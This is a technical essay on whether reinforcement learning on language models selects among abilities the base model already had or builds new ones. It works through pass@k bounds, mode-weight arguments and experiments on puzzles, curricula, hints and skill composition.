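The selection account becomes testable if one fixes the set of modes and says how rare a mode may be. Let wᵢ be the weight of mode i in the base model and sᵢ its success rate on a given problem. If training changes only the weights, the trained model's success rate s is an average of the sᵢ. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one mode, call it j, succeeds at a rate of s or more. The base model already uses that mode with probability wⱼ. Therefore

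s_base = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ ≥ wⱼsⱼ ≥ wⱼs

Suppose a trained model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the mode behind this had a weight of 1 per cent in the base model. The base model must then have succeeded at least 0.9 per cent of the time. Its chance of failing 1,000 times in a row is 0.991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 8,400.

If every mode has a weight of at least w, reweighting can multiply the success rate on a problem by at most 1/w. A minimum weight of 1 per cent therefore allows at most a hundredfold improvement. In the twenty-step example with independent errors, success rises by a factor of about 376,000, so a supporter of the selection account would have to find a mode with a weight below three in a million.

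The value of the minimum weight is a judgement call, but without a minimum the account reverts to its loosest version. A minimum of 1 per cent seems generous to the account for a broad persona such as a careful mathematician, since careful mathematics is not rare among texts that contain mathematics. It might be too strict for a specific programming trick.

Reweighting can still raise pass@k at large k, which people often take as a sign of a new ability. Cheng and colleagues analyse an idealized model that has a fixed library of strategies and succeeds whenever it picks a valid one. Reinforcement learning changes only how often it picks each strategy. They prove that pass@k can then rise or fall. For instance, if the model picks the only valid strategy for a problem 0.02 per cent of the time, it has a 19 per cent chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If training raises that share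 to 1 per cent, the model is almost certain to solve it in the same number of attempts. On a problem that requires a strategy the training discouraged, pass@k falls. Because the analysis assumes a fixed library, it shows that selection alone can raise pass@k, but not that this is what happens in real models.

### What zero successes show

If a model fails n times out of n, its true success rate may still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate at which such a run of failures would have a probability of only 5 per cent. Setting (1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

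s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in eight more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% | 0.15% |

After 128 failures, then, the model may still solve the problem once in 43 attempts, and about one group in six in a GRPO run could contain a correct answer. Such a result gives very little evidence about whether reinforcement learning would find correct answers to reward. Even after 16,384 failures, the success rate could still be 0.018 per cent, which is high enough to matter in training. Cheng and colleagues sampled 512 prompts with 16 answers each at every step for 200 steps, or 1.6 million answers in all. A strategy that succeeded at that rate would have earned a reward about 300 times.

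Problems near the limit can also switch between solved and unsolved by chance. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-14B-Base appeared to lose the ability to solve two of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and gain the ability to solve two from AIME 2025. In three of these four cases, the evidence was between one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 37 per cent chance of failing all of the next 1,024, even with no training in between.

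Pooling problems makes the test much stronger. If a model fails 128 times on each of 100 similar problems, the upper bound on its average success rate is 3/12,800, or 0.023 per cent. Pooling suits a test of the selection account because, under that account, a mode should work on many problems. A careful mode with a weight of 1 per cent might well not appear in 128 attempts at one problem, but it should appear in 12,800 attempts at problems it can solve.

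Combining the two bounds shows that newly solved problems, which a simple count treats alike, can differ greatly as evidence. The BoxNet puzzles, on which ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model, require a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets. Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been through post-training at Google, failed all 1,024 attempts at one of these puzzles. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it succeeded in 749. Its initial success rate was probably below 0.29 per cent and its final rate was 73 per cent, so a mode that explains the gain would have had a weight of at most about 0.4 per cent. The limit is 4 per cent for a programming problem that went from 0 successes to 74, and 12 per cent for an AIME problem that went from 0 to 24. For an AIME problem that went from 0 to 1, there is no limit.

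The BoxNet puzzle is the most interesting of these, but it doesn't refute a minimum weight of 1 per cent. A mode with that weight and a 73 per cent success rate would fail all 1,024 attempts in about one in 1,800 tests, and across 100 puzzles there is a 5 per cent chance of at least one such case. A bigger problem is that Cheng and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which removes a mode entirely if its first token has a probability of 1 per cent and one other token has the remaining 99 per cent. A proper test of the bound would sample from the model's unaltered probabilities.

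The training data are also a reason to suspect selection here. Practice on mathematics can't have taught the model much about boxes, but it could have strengthened a general habit of checking that a plan meets every goal. In the one pair of answers that Cheng and colleagues describe, both plans were in the correct format, but the earlier one delivered a single box and the later one delivered all three.

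### New at one level and old at another

Selection can operate on whole answers, on the steps within them or on broad modes, and people who disagree about a gain are sometimes talking about different levels. For example, on one programming problem from Cheng and colleagues, eight of 16 answers from Qwen3-14B-Base used binary search, a method that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. After training, all 16 did. On another problem, none of the base model's 16 answers used binary search, but 11 of the trained model's did. The method was new for that problem, but the base model already used it on the first.

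Across 240 questions, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers followed an approach that was missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of novelty at any level, because an approach absent from 16 samples can still have a probability of up to 17 per cent. A second set of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some approaches that the first set lacked. The trained model used fewer approaches per question than the base model, with an average of 2.66 against 3.24.

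Rare answers can consist of fairly ordinary steps. *MInTRL* (2026) describes a training method that corrects a few tokens in a model's own attempts, and it bounds how rare the corrected answers can be. If an answer has at most N corrections, and each corrected token had a probability of at least ν under the model, the whole answer is at most 1/νᴺ times less likely under the model than under the corrected process. Five corrected tokens, each with a probability of 1 per cent, can make an answer ten billion times less likely. No feasible test that samples whole answers would find it, but a test that samples each step would find every part of it within a few hundred samples.

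For the optimum of regularised reinforcement learning, selecting answers and selecting steps are mathematically the same thing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the step-by-step form:

π*(yₕ | x, y₁, …, yₕ₋₁) ∝ π_ref(yₕ | x, y₁, …, yₕ₋₁) · exp(Q(x, y₁, …, yₕ)/β)

Here yₕ is the next step, and Q is high if the reference model would often earn a reward by continuing from that point. The reference model supplies the candidate steps, but its own probabilities need not reflect Q. A model that learns to choose steps with high Q has learned which ones lead to success. People who agree on every measurement can still differ over whether to call this pure selection among steps or a new planning skill.

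Some evidence suggests that the selection happens mostly near the start of an answer. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports on a public GRPO run in which single-attempt accuracy rose from 12.1 to 42.9 per cent between steps 25 and 450, while pass@256 fell from 75.0 to 62.1. The researchers measured the likelihood of 232 valid, solver-constructed solutions before and after training. Training made these solutions less likely, and the drop per token was about eleven times as large up to the first arithmetic operator as it was afterwards. Training had therefore mostly changed which solutions the model would start, with much less effect on its ability to continue a solution once given the opening, as one would expect if training selected among openings.

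Qu proposes a more general test of steps, the handoff curve. The experimenter gives the starting model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. In the twenty-step example, the model finishes about one time in 1,000 when given ten steps and one time in 32 when given fifteen. The curve rises smoothly because the model can perform every step some of the time. If the model lacked the operation needed at step twelve, the curve would stay near zero until the experimenter supplied that step, then jump. A few thousand samples can distinguish these cases, whereas tests of complete answers would need millions.

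### The network and the algorithm it has learned

Some supporters of the selection account try to keep it from being trivial by distinguishing a network from the algorithm it has learned. Suppose a network trained as a calculator assigns a small softmax probability to the word "duck" after "2 + 2 =". If the sampler picks "duck", the network has not used its calculator algorithm to produce it. Similarly, one could force a language model to output a proof from the distant future, token by token. Each token has a positive probability, but the model's internal activity would not amount to working out the proof.

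On this view, the samples one can realistically draw show what the learned algorithm can do. Correct answers that would turn up only through noise, in an impossibly large number of samples, don't count. The selection account is then that pretraining creates the algorithm and reinforcement learning picks the best of what that algorithm can output. This claim could be false, unlike the claim about strings.

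One objection is that pass@k does not measure whether training added a capability, since lost diversity alone can lower the score at large k. A deeper objection is that each reinforcement learning update changes the network that produces the next batch of answers, so training is not a single selection from a fixed set of outputs. Updates strengthen whatever computation led to rewarded answers, and later updates build on it. If some way of answering starts at odds of one in a million and each round doubles those odds, they are about even after twenty rounds. Many such changes could add up to an algorithm that produces answers the base model never would.

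The distinction is sensible and causes little trouble within ordinary sampling budgets. If a model gets a hard-to-guess answer right once in 1,000 attempts, random noise is not a plausible explanation. But nobody has said exactly where a learned algorithm ends, or how many small changes turn it into a different one. Until someone does, supporters of the selection account can say the old algorithm could have produced any gain, opponents can attribute the same gain to a new algorithm, and sampling more answers won't resolve the disagreement.

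### What would count against each version

- Nothing could count against the claim that training reweights strings, so nothing can support it either.
- If trained models matched the optimum for a fixed reward of 1 or 0, success would never fall on any problem, and the relative frequencies of different correct answers would never change. Success does fall on some problems, so this version is already wrong as a general description.
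- Another version holds that the starting model could find every solution within some practical number of samples. A problem that the trained model solves often, and the starting model never solves within that number, would refute it. The number has to be fixed beforehand, and the sampler must not discard improbable tokens.
- If the modes are fixed and none has a weight below w, a success rate that rises by more than a factor of 1/w would count against the account. With a minimum weight of 1 per cent, an example would be a class of problems that the starting model solves less than once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model solves 90 per cent of the time.
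- Selection among steps would fail as an explanation if the trained model reliably took a necessary step that the starting model almost never took, even when given all the correct steps before it. The experimenter would also have to check that the starting model had no other route to the answer.
- For the version about learned algorithms, the evidence would have to come from inside the network. Researchers would need to find a computation that the trained model relies on and show that the starting model has nothing equivalent.

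## Learning tasks on which the starting model never succeeds

A selection account that limits how rare a mode may be would be wrong if training made a model reliable at something it had practically never done before. Several groups have taken models from no observed successes to high scores, usually by giving some kind of help during training. Reinforcement learning seems poorly suited to this without help, because it learns from the model's own correct answers and here there are none to start with. How much a result counts against the selection account depends on the kind of help, since a worked solution from a stronger model may contain something the learner lacked, while a set of easier problems contains no solutions.

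### Groups with no correct answer

A model learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer is wrong. If a problem is so hard that this happens every time, the model can train on it for days without learning anything.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group is useful. If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

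q = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

When the model's success rate p is very small, the share of useful groups is roughly G times p, where G is the number of answers per group. With 16 answers per group, about 15 per cent of groups are useful if the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but only 0.16 per cent if it succeeds 0.01 per cent of the time. A rare success still has a large effect. If m of the G answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((G − m)/m), so a single success among 16 gets +3.87 while each failure gets −0.26.

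Many training systems discard groups of all-wrong answers and sample other problems instead. This keeps useless groups out of the update, but as *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes, it cannot produce a correct answer to a problem for which the model has none.

### Small steps away from the starting model

Each update reweights the current model's answers, not the starting model's, so many small updates can make a very rare answer common. But something has to shift the model toward the solution before it first solves the problem. Practice on other problems can do this because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a hard problem needs three different moves, and the model gets each one right 1 per cent of the time, independently. It solves the problem once in a million attempts. On an easier problem that needs only one of the moves, it succeeds once in a hundred attempts,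 which is often enough to learn from. If practice raises each move to 90 per cent, and the model makes the moves equally well inside the hard problem, it will solve the hard problem 73 per cent of the time without having received a reward on it.

The starting model could not in practice produce the complete solution, although a supporter of the selection account can fairly reply that it could already produce each step. The process can also repeat, since once the model produces those steps reliably, it may find a further step that was too rare to find at the start. DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess by playing against itself, so reinforcement learning can build skill that was absent at the start.

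In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse this process mathematically in a very small transformer. The transformer must apply a series of operations in the right order, and it earns a reward only if the final result is correct. It gets an exponentially weak signal if it is trained only on long problems. If the training mixture includes problems at gradually increasing levels of difficulty, success at each level makes the next one learnable. When the gaps between levels are large, performance plateaus for a long time and then jumps suddenly. The researchers build the individual operations into the network and freeze them, so their analysis explains how a model could learn to chain operations it already has, but not how it could learn a new one.

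### Partial credit in an invented language

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks for testing whether reinforcement learning can teach procedures the starting model could not carry out. DELTA's main task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours. One kind of component removes the first colour and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's drawings with their own text language and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, a program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, and reject it otherwise.

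The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles, sampling 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles at every step. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, training made no progress. Even with a true success rate of one in a million, the model would have solved a puzzle only once every 1,300 steps, or about once every four days on the 16 processors they used.

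They next rewarded each program for the fraction of tests it passed. The programs in a group could now earn different rewards, so the advantages no longer vanished. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of its programs passing every test. Partial credit can reward the wrong behaviour here, because a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

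Training succeeded when it began with partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole test set. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without any. They saw the same pattern on HAS with a different model, Nemotron-14B.

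The model probably wrote some correct programs during the flat stretch. It wrote about 346,000 programs in those 450 steps, so a success rate of 0.01 per cent would have produced about 35 correct ones, each receiving a large advantage. A success rate that grows in proportion to its current value also looks flat on a linear scale for a long time before it rises steeply, so the jump need not mark a sudden discovery. Consistent with this, the jump came earlier when Sun and colleagues saved successful programs and put them back into later groups. Showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often stuck to its original wrong program.

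### What the training added

DELTA is strong evidence against the version of the selection account in which every mode has a weight of at least 1 per cent. The starting model failed 12,800 times in a row, which by the 3/n rule puts its average success rate below about 0.023 per cent. Training therefore multiplied that rate by more than 4,000, while reweighting such modes could have multiplied it by at most 100. Sun and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and list no top-p cut-off, so their sampling settings probably did not exclude rare successes.

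Selection among steps is harder to rule out. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the untrained model already planned the right type of program, a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has matched. But its code broke the syntax rules, and the program rejected the robot at the first unexpected colour, so it would have missed a sequence in the middle of a tape. The trained model wrote the same type of machine in valid code, and its machine returned to an earlier state after a mismatch. In this case, training added the ability to turn a strategy the model already had into a working program, an ability the starting model apparently lacked. A handoff curve could show whether the starting model would finish such a program if given a correct beginning, but Sun and colleagues did not measure one.

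The model lacked more than syntax. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used easier puzzles instead of partial credit. The model practised three basic families, then one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and then HAS. After practising REGEX, in which programs check whether a tape matches a repeating pattern, the model mastered HAS almost completely. After practising COMPR, in which programs read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold, its success rate on HAS stayed low. Both sequences gave the model practice with the language, but only REGEX involved matching patterns.

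In the partial-credit run, the model wrote every program itself, and the only outside information was the test scores. Those scores contain information about the task, and a model can acquire something new by learning from thousands of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, extract more information from each failure. They have a model read the feedback on its failed program, write a diagnosis and add the lesson to a running set of notes. They then train the model, without the notes, to match the token probabilities it gives when it can see them. On HAS, a related 4B model trained this way, with no stronger model involved, reached 35.8 per cent after one pass through the training puzzles, against 0.57 per cent for a similar method without the diagnoses and notes.

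Partial credit does not always work. On a harder Manufactoria family, PREPEND, a program must put given colours at the front of the tape. A program can add colours only at the end, so it must add the new ones there and then move the whole original tape behind them. The model's partial score rose a little, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. Either the necessary idea was too rare for the model to find, or the partial scores did not guide the model towards it.

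### How far the skill carries over

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that predict the path of a bouncing object. They trained the model on six families of basic problems, each with its own complication, such as gravity or a rotating container. The starting model could already solve some of these problems, so the experiment does not show how far a skill learned from zero would transfer. The model made little progress for about 200 steps, then its training success rate jumped to roughly 70 per cent.

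On new basic problems, the trained model scored between 70 and 85 per cent, depending on the family. With smaller containers and faster motion, it scored 50 to 75 per cent on easy problems, 15 to 50 per cent on medium ones and less than 10 per cent on hard ones. It scored 60 to 70 per cent on some unseen pairs of complications, such as a moving container with gravity, where it had scored close to zero before training. But its score stayed near zero on special starting positions that make the motion perfectly periodic. The model had learned a procedure that extended to moderately harder cases, which is more than memorising solutions but well short of a general understanding of the physics.

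### Easier problems in the mix

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) overcame the lack of rewards by changing only the training problems. The model receives a list of the links in a star-shaped network and must name the points on the path from the centre to a stated end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded on networks with ten branches of length ten.

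They first tried four training methods on these networks alone, and all four failed:

- Plain reinforcement learning, with a variant of GRPO, had no correct answers to reward.
- VinePPO scores each step by whether it makes success more likely, which it estimates by finishing the answer several times from before and after the step. Every attempt failed, so every step scored zero.
- Rewarding Progress also scores steps, but has another model finish the answers. Even helpers that could solve 65 or 85 per cent of the networks did not rescue training. They gave non-zero scores at least half the time, but the learner often ended up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers' behaviour was too unlike the learner's.
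- Best-of-N fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right, which should encourage variety. With almost every answer wrong, the penalties grew so large that the model again fell into repetition, and a stronger penalty on drift stopped the repetition but taught it nothing.

All four methods worked on networks with three branches of length three, where the model initially succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Even so, the failures are evidence only about particular implementations on one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of those implementations themselves.

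They then went back to the plain method and added easier networks.

| Networks used in training | Result on ten branches of length ten |
|---|---|
| Only five branches of length five | About 65% |
| The hard networks and five branches of length five | About 85% |
| The hard networks and two branches of length five | No improvement |
| The hard networks and five branches of length two | No improvement |
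| All four kinds | Learns to solve them |

The first row is the clearest evidence that learning carries over through shared parameters. The model never practised on the hard networks, yet its success rate on them rose from zero to about 65 per cent. Nobody showed it a solution to any network. It could succeed on the easier networks, and it built up a search procedure from its own attempts. That procedure may consist of operations it could already perform some of the time, such as following a branch to its end and going back to try another.

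It is less clear why two of the mixtures failed. In the mixture with two-branch problems, the model learned to check only two branches before answering, and in the mixture with branches of length two, it learned to look the answer up directly in the list. But checking two branches out of ten should still succeed about a fifth of the time, so the model must also have had trouble following long branches. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which will help.

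This advice may not hold for mathematics. *POPE* (2026) finds that as a model learns to solve some easy problems through reinforcement learning, it can get worse at solving harder ones. The difference could arise because the easy and hard networks require the same procedure, whereas two mathematics problems may have little in common. The right difficulty also changes as the model improves. *Question Begets Question* (2026) uses a system that writes new competition problems by varying old ones. The model improved when the system varied problems that the model solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. When the system also varied problems that the model usually failed, accuracy peaked at 13.3 per cent and then fell to between 10 and 12 per cent.

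### Hints that training later withdraws

If no suitable easier problems exist, a trainer can make them from a hard problem by revealing the start of its solution. Suppose a solution has four stages, and the model gets each one right one time in a hundred. It would need about 100 million attempts to find the whole solution, but only about a hundred to find the last stage if given the first three. Once it can reliably finish from there, the trainer reveals only the first two stages, and the model again needs about a hundred attempts to find the third. Working back to the first stage this way takes four searches of about a hundred attempts each.

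*Max Out GRPO Signal* automates this idea. It adjusts the length of the revealed part so that a chosen share of each group succeeds, then shortens it to nothing by the end of training. It excludes the revealed text from the update so that the model does not learn by copying it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) first lets the model try without help and reveals part of a solution only for problems on which every attempt failed. *POPE* trains on equal numbers of hard problems with and without a partial solution. Large developers use such methods too. Baidu attached the opening of a worked chain of thought to hard problems and gradually shortened it, according to its *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026).

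A partial solution supplies new information even if the model never trains on its text. It puts the model in a promising position that the model would almost never have reached alone, and success from there shows which kinds of position are worth reaching. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) notes that these methods generally require solutions written by people or by a stronger model. *Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that a model may get better at using hints without getting much better at working alone. The relevant score is therefore always the one without hints.

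Hints can come from a copy of the same model rather than a stronger one. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to break problems into simpler questions. This copy earns a reward if another model, given those questions, solves the original problem at least once in several attempts. A second copy then practises on problems it usually fails, with the questions as hints, and learns to write its successful answers without them. The hints raised pass@k even before this practice, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the model already had the knowledge but could not put it together unaided. The selection account can explain this gain quite easily, at least for problems the model could solve once it had the hints.

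### Worked examples and teachers' solutions

In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put two solved examples of similar problems before the question, rather than revealing part of the answer. They do this for half of the questions at first and for none by the end of training. Across five kinds of puzzle and two 3B models, the method beat plain GRPO in all ten comparisons, by 1.3 to 22.3 points. The largest gain was in sorting words, where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 1.3 per cent before training, 53.3 after plain GRPO and 75.7 after training with the examples. On the one puzzle where they tried it, showing examples for every question at the start of training was worse than showing none. With RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the examples helped on three kinds of puzzle and hurt on two.

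The starting models could solve most of these puzzles, but only rarely. Their success rate was closest to zero on Q, an unusual programming language for financial databases. A 7B model that had already been through extra pretraining on Q solved none of the 136 test problems in five runs. Plain GRPO, with partial credit for passing some of the tests, raised its success rate to 5.0 per cent, and adding the examples raised it to 26.3 per cent. Showing examples to the starting model without training it gave only 0.4 per cent, so the improvement required training. But 680 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.44 per cent, and the rise from there to 26.3 per cent is about sixtyfold, which a mode with a weight of 1 per cent could explain. Only 3.1 per cent of the starting model's programs were valid Q, so many of the early failures may have been due to syntax.

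The examples also brought in outside information. GPT-5.2 wrote the reasoning for the puzzles. After training, the smaller model sorted words by comparing character codes, much as the examples did. It probably knew many of the codes already, in which case the examples mostly taught it to use them. For Q, the examples were 50 working programs without reasoning, and they may have taught the model idioms it had not learned from its extra pretraining.

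Cai and colleagues use a teacher more directly. They find problems at the edge of the model's ability by sampling up to 256 answers to each training problem. They then fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeat the process three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem 256 times. They also failed on 38 problems that their starting models had solved. Chance could explain some of these changes, but not such a lopsided result.

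However, some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues record 0 per cent on AIME 2024 with one attempt for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, while DeepSeek reported 86 per cent for the same model. A tight limit on answer length could explain this, because the model writes very long answers. Training may then have taught it mainly to finish within the limit. That model accounts for 161 of the 538 unsolved cases and 39 of the 226 gains. Ordinary RLVR also did not always do worse than the full method. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent without any teacher, a slightly larger gain.

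A few dozen solutions seem too few to teach much mathematics, but they could easily teach a habit such as checking one's work halfway through, which Cai and colleagues asked the teacher to demonstrate. Cai and colleagues did not report a run with the same choice of problems but without the teacher's solutions, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the teacher and how much from practising at the right difficulty.

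## Combining known skills into new procedures

When a model learns a task it used to fail, it is often unclear what it had been missing. The DELTA puzzles, for instance, required both an unfamiliar syntax and a strategy. Experiments on composition separate having the component skills from being able to combine them. Researchers first teach a model several atomic skills, each a single operation, and check that it has learned them. They then set tasks that need several of these operations in a row. A model that fails these tasks already has the parts, so if reinforcement learning then makes it succeed, most of the gain must lie in how it combines them. Researchers can also invent the operations, so that the pretraining data contain no example of the combined task.

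### Nested string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or doubling every letter. Each had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what the function did.

The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time, by rejection fine-tuning. The model was given a function's definition and worked out its output for a given string. It was then trained on its own correct answers with the definition removed from the prompt, so it had to recall what each function did from its name. In the second stage, the researchers split the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems built from one group, and tested it on problems built from the other, whose functions it had learned individually but never been trained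 to combine.

One of their problems asks for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The solution works outwards from the innermost function:

1. func_2 removes the vowels, which leaves htk.
2. func_14 doubles every letter, which gives hhttkk.
3. func_10 alternates lower and upper case, which gives hHtTkK.

After the first stage alone, the model only changed the case of the original word and answered hToEk. After further reinforcement learning on single functions, it left out the doubling and answered hTk. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, it started by doubling the letters of the original word, then went back, removed the vowels first and reached the right answer.

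Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from 5 per cent or less to about 30 per cent, and on four-function problems from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent. No training problem had more than two functions, and the only reward was for a correct final string. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90 per cent, but accuracy on three-function problems stayed near zero. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems reached 15 per cent on new two-function problems, compared with 64 per cent for reinforcement learning, and never passed 2.6 per cent on three-function problems.

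Yuan and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the mistakes on three-function problems. More than half of the starting model's answers ignored the nesting, and over a third misread it. Neither of the two weaker methods changed these shares much. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, no answers ignored the nesting. About 28 per cent were correct, and 55 per cent followed the right order but got one function wrong.

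Those remaining errors build up faster than independent errors would. A score of 64 per cent on two functions corresponds to about 80 per cent per function, which would give 51 per cent on three, but the actual score was about 30 per cent. One likely reason is that some functions lengthen the string, so later functions act on longer inputs than the model was trained on.

### Transfer to a number puzzle

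In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the basic skills of both Countdown and the string task, and it solved about 17 per cent of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on string-task problems with one and two functions raised this to 35 per cent, although it included no Countdown puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single functions alone gave about 20 per cent. On puzzles with four numbers, the model trained to combine functions solved about 6 per cent, and the others solved almost none.

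A model with the same string training but no Countdown training failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that composition transfers only to tasks whose atomic skills the model already has. But Llama could surely add and subtract before this training, so the complete failure may be partly due to the answer format, or to what the model forgot while training on strings. The transfer might also have come from a broad habit of working through every part of a problem, which is the kind of mode that training would favour under the selection account.

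### What averages can hide

On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that a new skill can therefore go unnoticed on benchmarks of mixed difficulty. For example, on a benchmark with 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones, training might let a model solve three of the hard problems for the first time, while lost diversity leaves it unable to solve three of the easy ones. Its pass@k at large k would not change.

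This is a fair criticism of averages, but it doesn't explain the results of Wu and colleagues, who counted problems one by one and still found few gains. Yuan and colleagues make a second argument that fits those results better. If a model can already solve most of its training problems, reinforcement learning puts little pressure on it to develop anything new.

Cheng and colleagues showed that selection among existing strategies can produce a growing lead at large k, so such a lead does not prove that a model has learned a new skill. The starting model already showed the whole skill, though rarely. Accuracy on the three- and four-function problems rose by a factor of roughly 6 to 15, and increasing the weight of a mode that started at 1 per cent could explain a factor of up to 100.

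### Shortcuts in a known grammar

Llama's pretraining data also included a lot of code, in which functions routinely call other functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small transformer from scratch on data they had generated.

The data came from a grammar of 20 letters with rules that replace a letter with a longer string, such as a → qs, q → nd and s → iq. Pretraining used long chains of random moves, each of which applied one rule forwards to expand a word or backwards to contract it. Reinforcement learning then trained the model to shrink a word that had grown from a single letter back to that letter. For example, it could contract ndiq to qiq, then to qs, then to a.

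Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. At the first level of difficulty, the model could solve a problem within the limit by applying one rule at a time. Each further level needed one more step than would fit, so the model had to combine rules into shortcuts. A sequential shortcut, such as nds → a, applies one rule to the result of another. A parallel shortcut, such as ndiq → qs, applies two separate rules at once. The pretraining moves included neither kind.

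With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the first level, 3 of 16 at the second and 1 of 16 at the third. It solved none of the 32 problems at the fourth and fifth levels. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning on the first three levels, the model could reliably solve problems from the top two levels within 16 attempts.

That is hard to reconcile with a minimum mode weight of 1 per cent. The pretrained model failed 32,768 times in a row at the top two levels, so by the 3/n rule its average success rate was probably below 0.01 per cent. With that minimum, reweighting could have raised the rate to at most about 0.9 per cent, and the share of problems solved within 16 attempts to at most about 15 per cent. However, much of the difficulty comes from the length limit. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved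 some of these problems one rule at a time, so the experiment shows only that the model learned a shorter method.

The reward checked only the form of the answer and its last letter, so the model could have earned it with steps that broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step because they knew the whole grammar. At first, successful answers mostly used single rules. Sequential shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single rules by about 12,500. Parallel shortcuts became common later still. The model found new sequential shortcuts fastest at around iteration 10,000. By the end, it mostly reused ones it had used before, so it had built up a stock of methods.

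### Why rejection fine-tuning copies bad steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the pretrained model with rejection fine-tuning on the same problems. It improved faster at first than the model trained with reinforcement learning, but levelled off while the other kept improving. It tried plenty of shortcuts, but many more of them were invalid than with reinforcement learning, and the invalid share stayed high throughout.

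The way GRPO compares answers to the same problem offers an explanation. Take a group of G answers, of which n are correct. Suppose that a certain step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain the step gives

√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The square root is always positive, so the bracket determines the sign. GRPO reinforces the step if it is more common among correct answers than among wrong ones, and discourages it if it is less common.

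In a group of eight with two correct answers, the advantages are again +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If an invalid shortcut appears in one correct answer and four wrong ones, its total advantage is 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.6, so the update makes it less likely. A valid shortcut that appears in both correct answers and one wrong one gets about +2.9. Rejection fine-tuning discards the six wrong answers and trains on every token of the two correct ones. The invalid shortcut appears in one of those two, and nothing in the training text shows that it usually led to failure.

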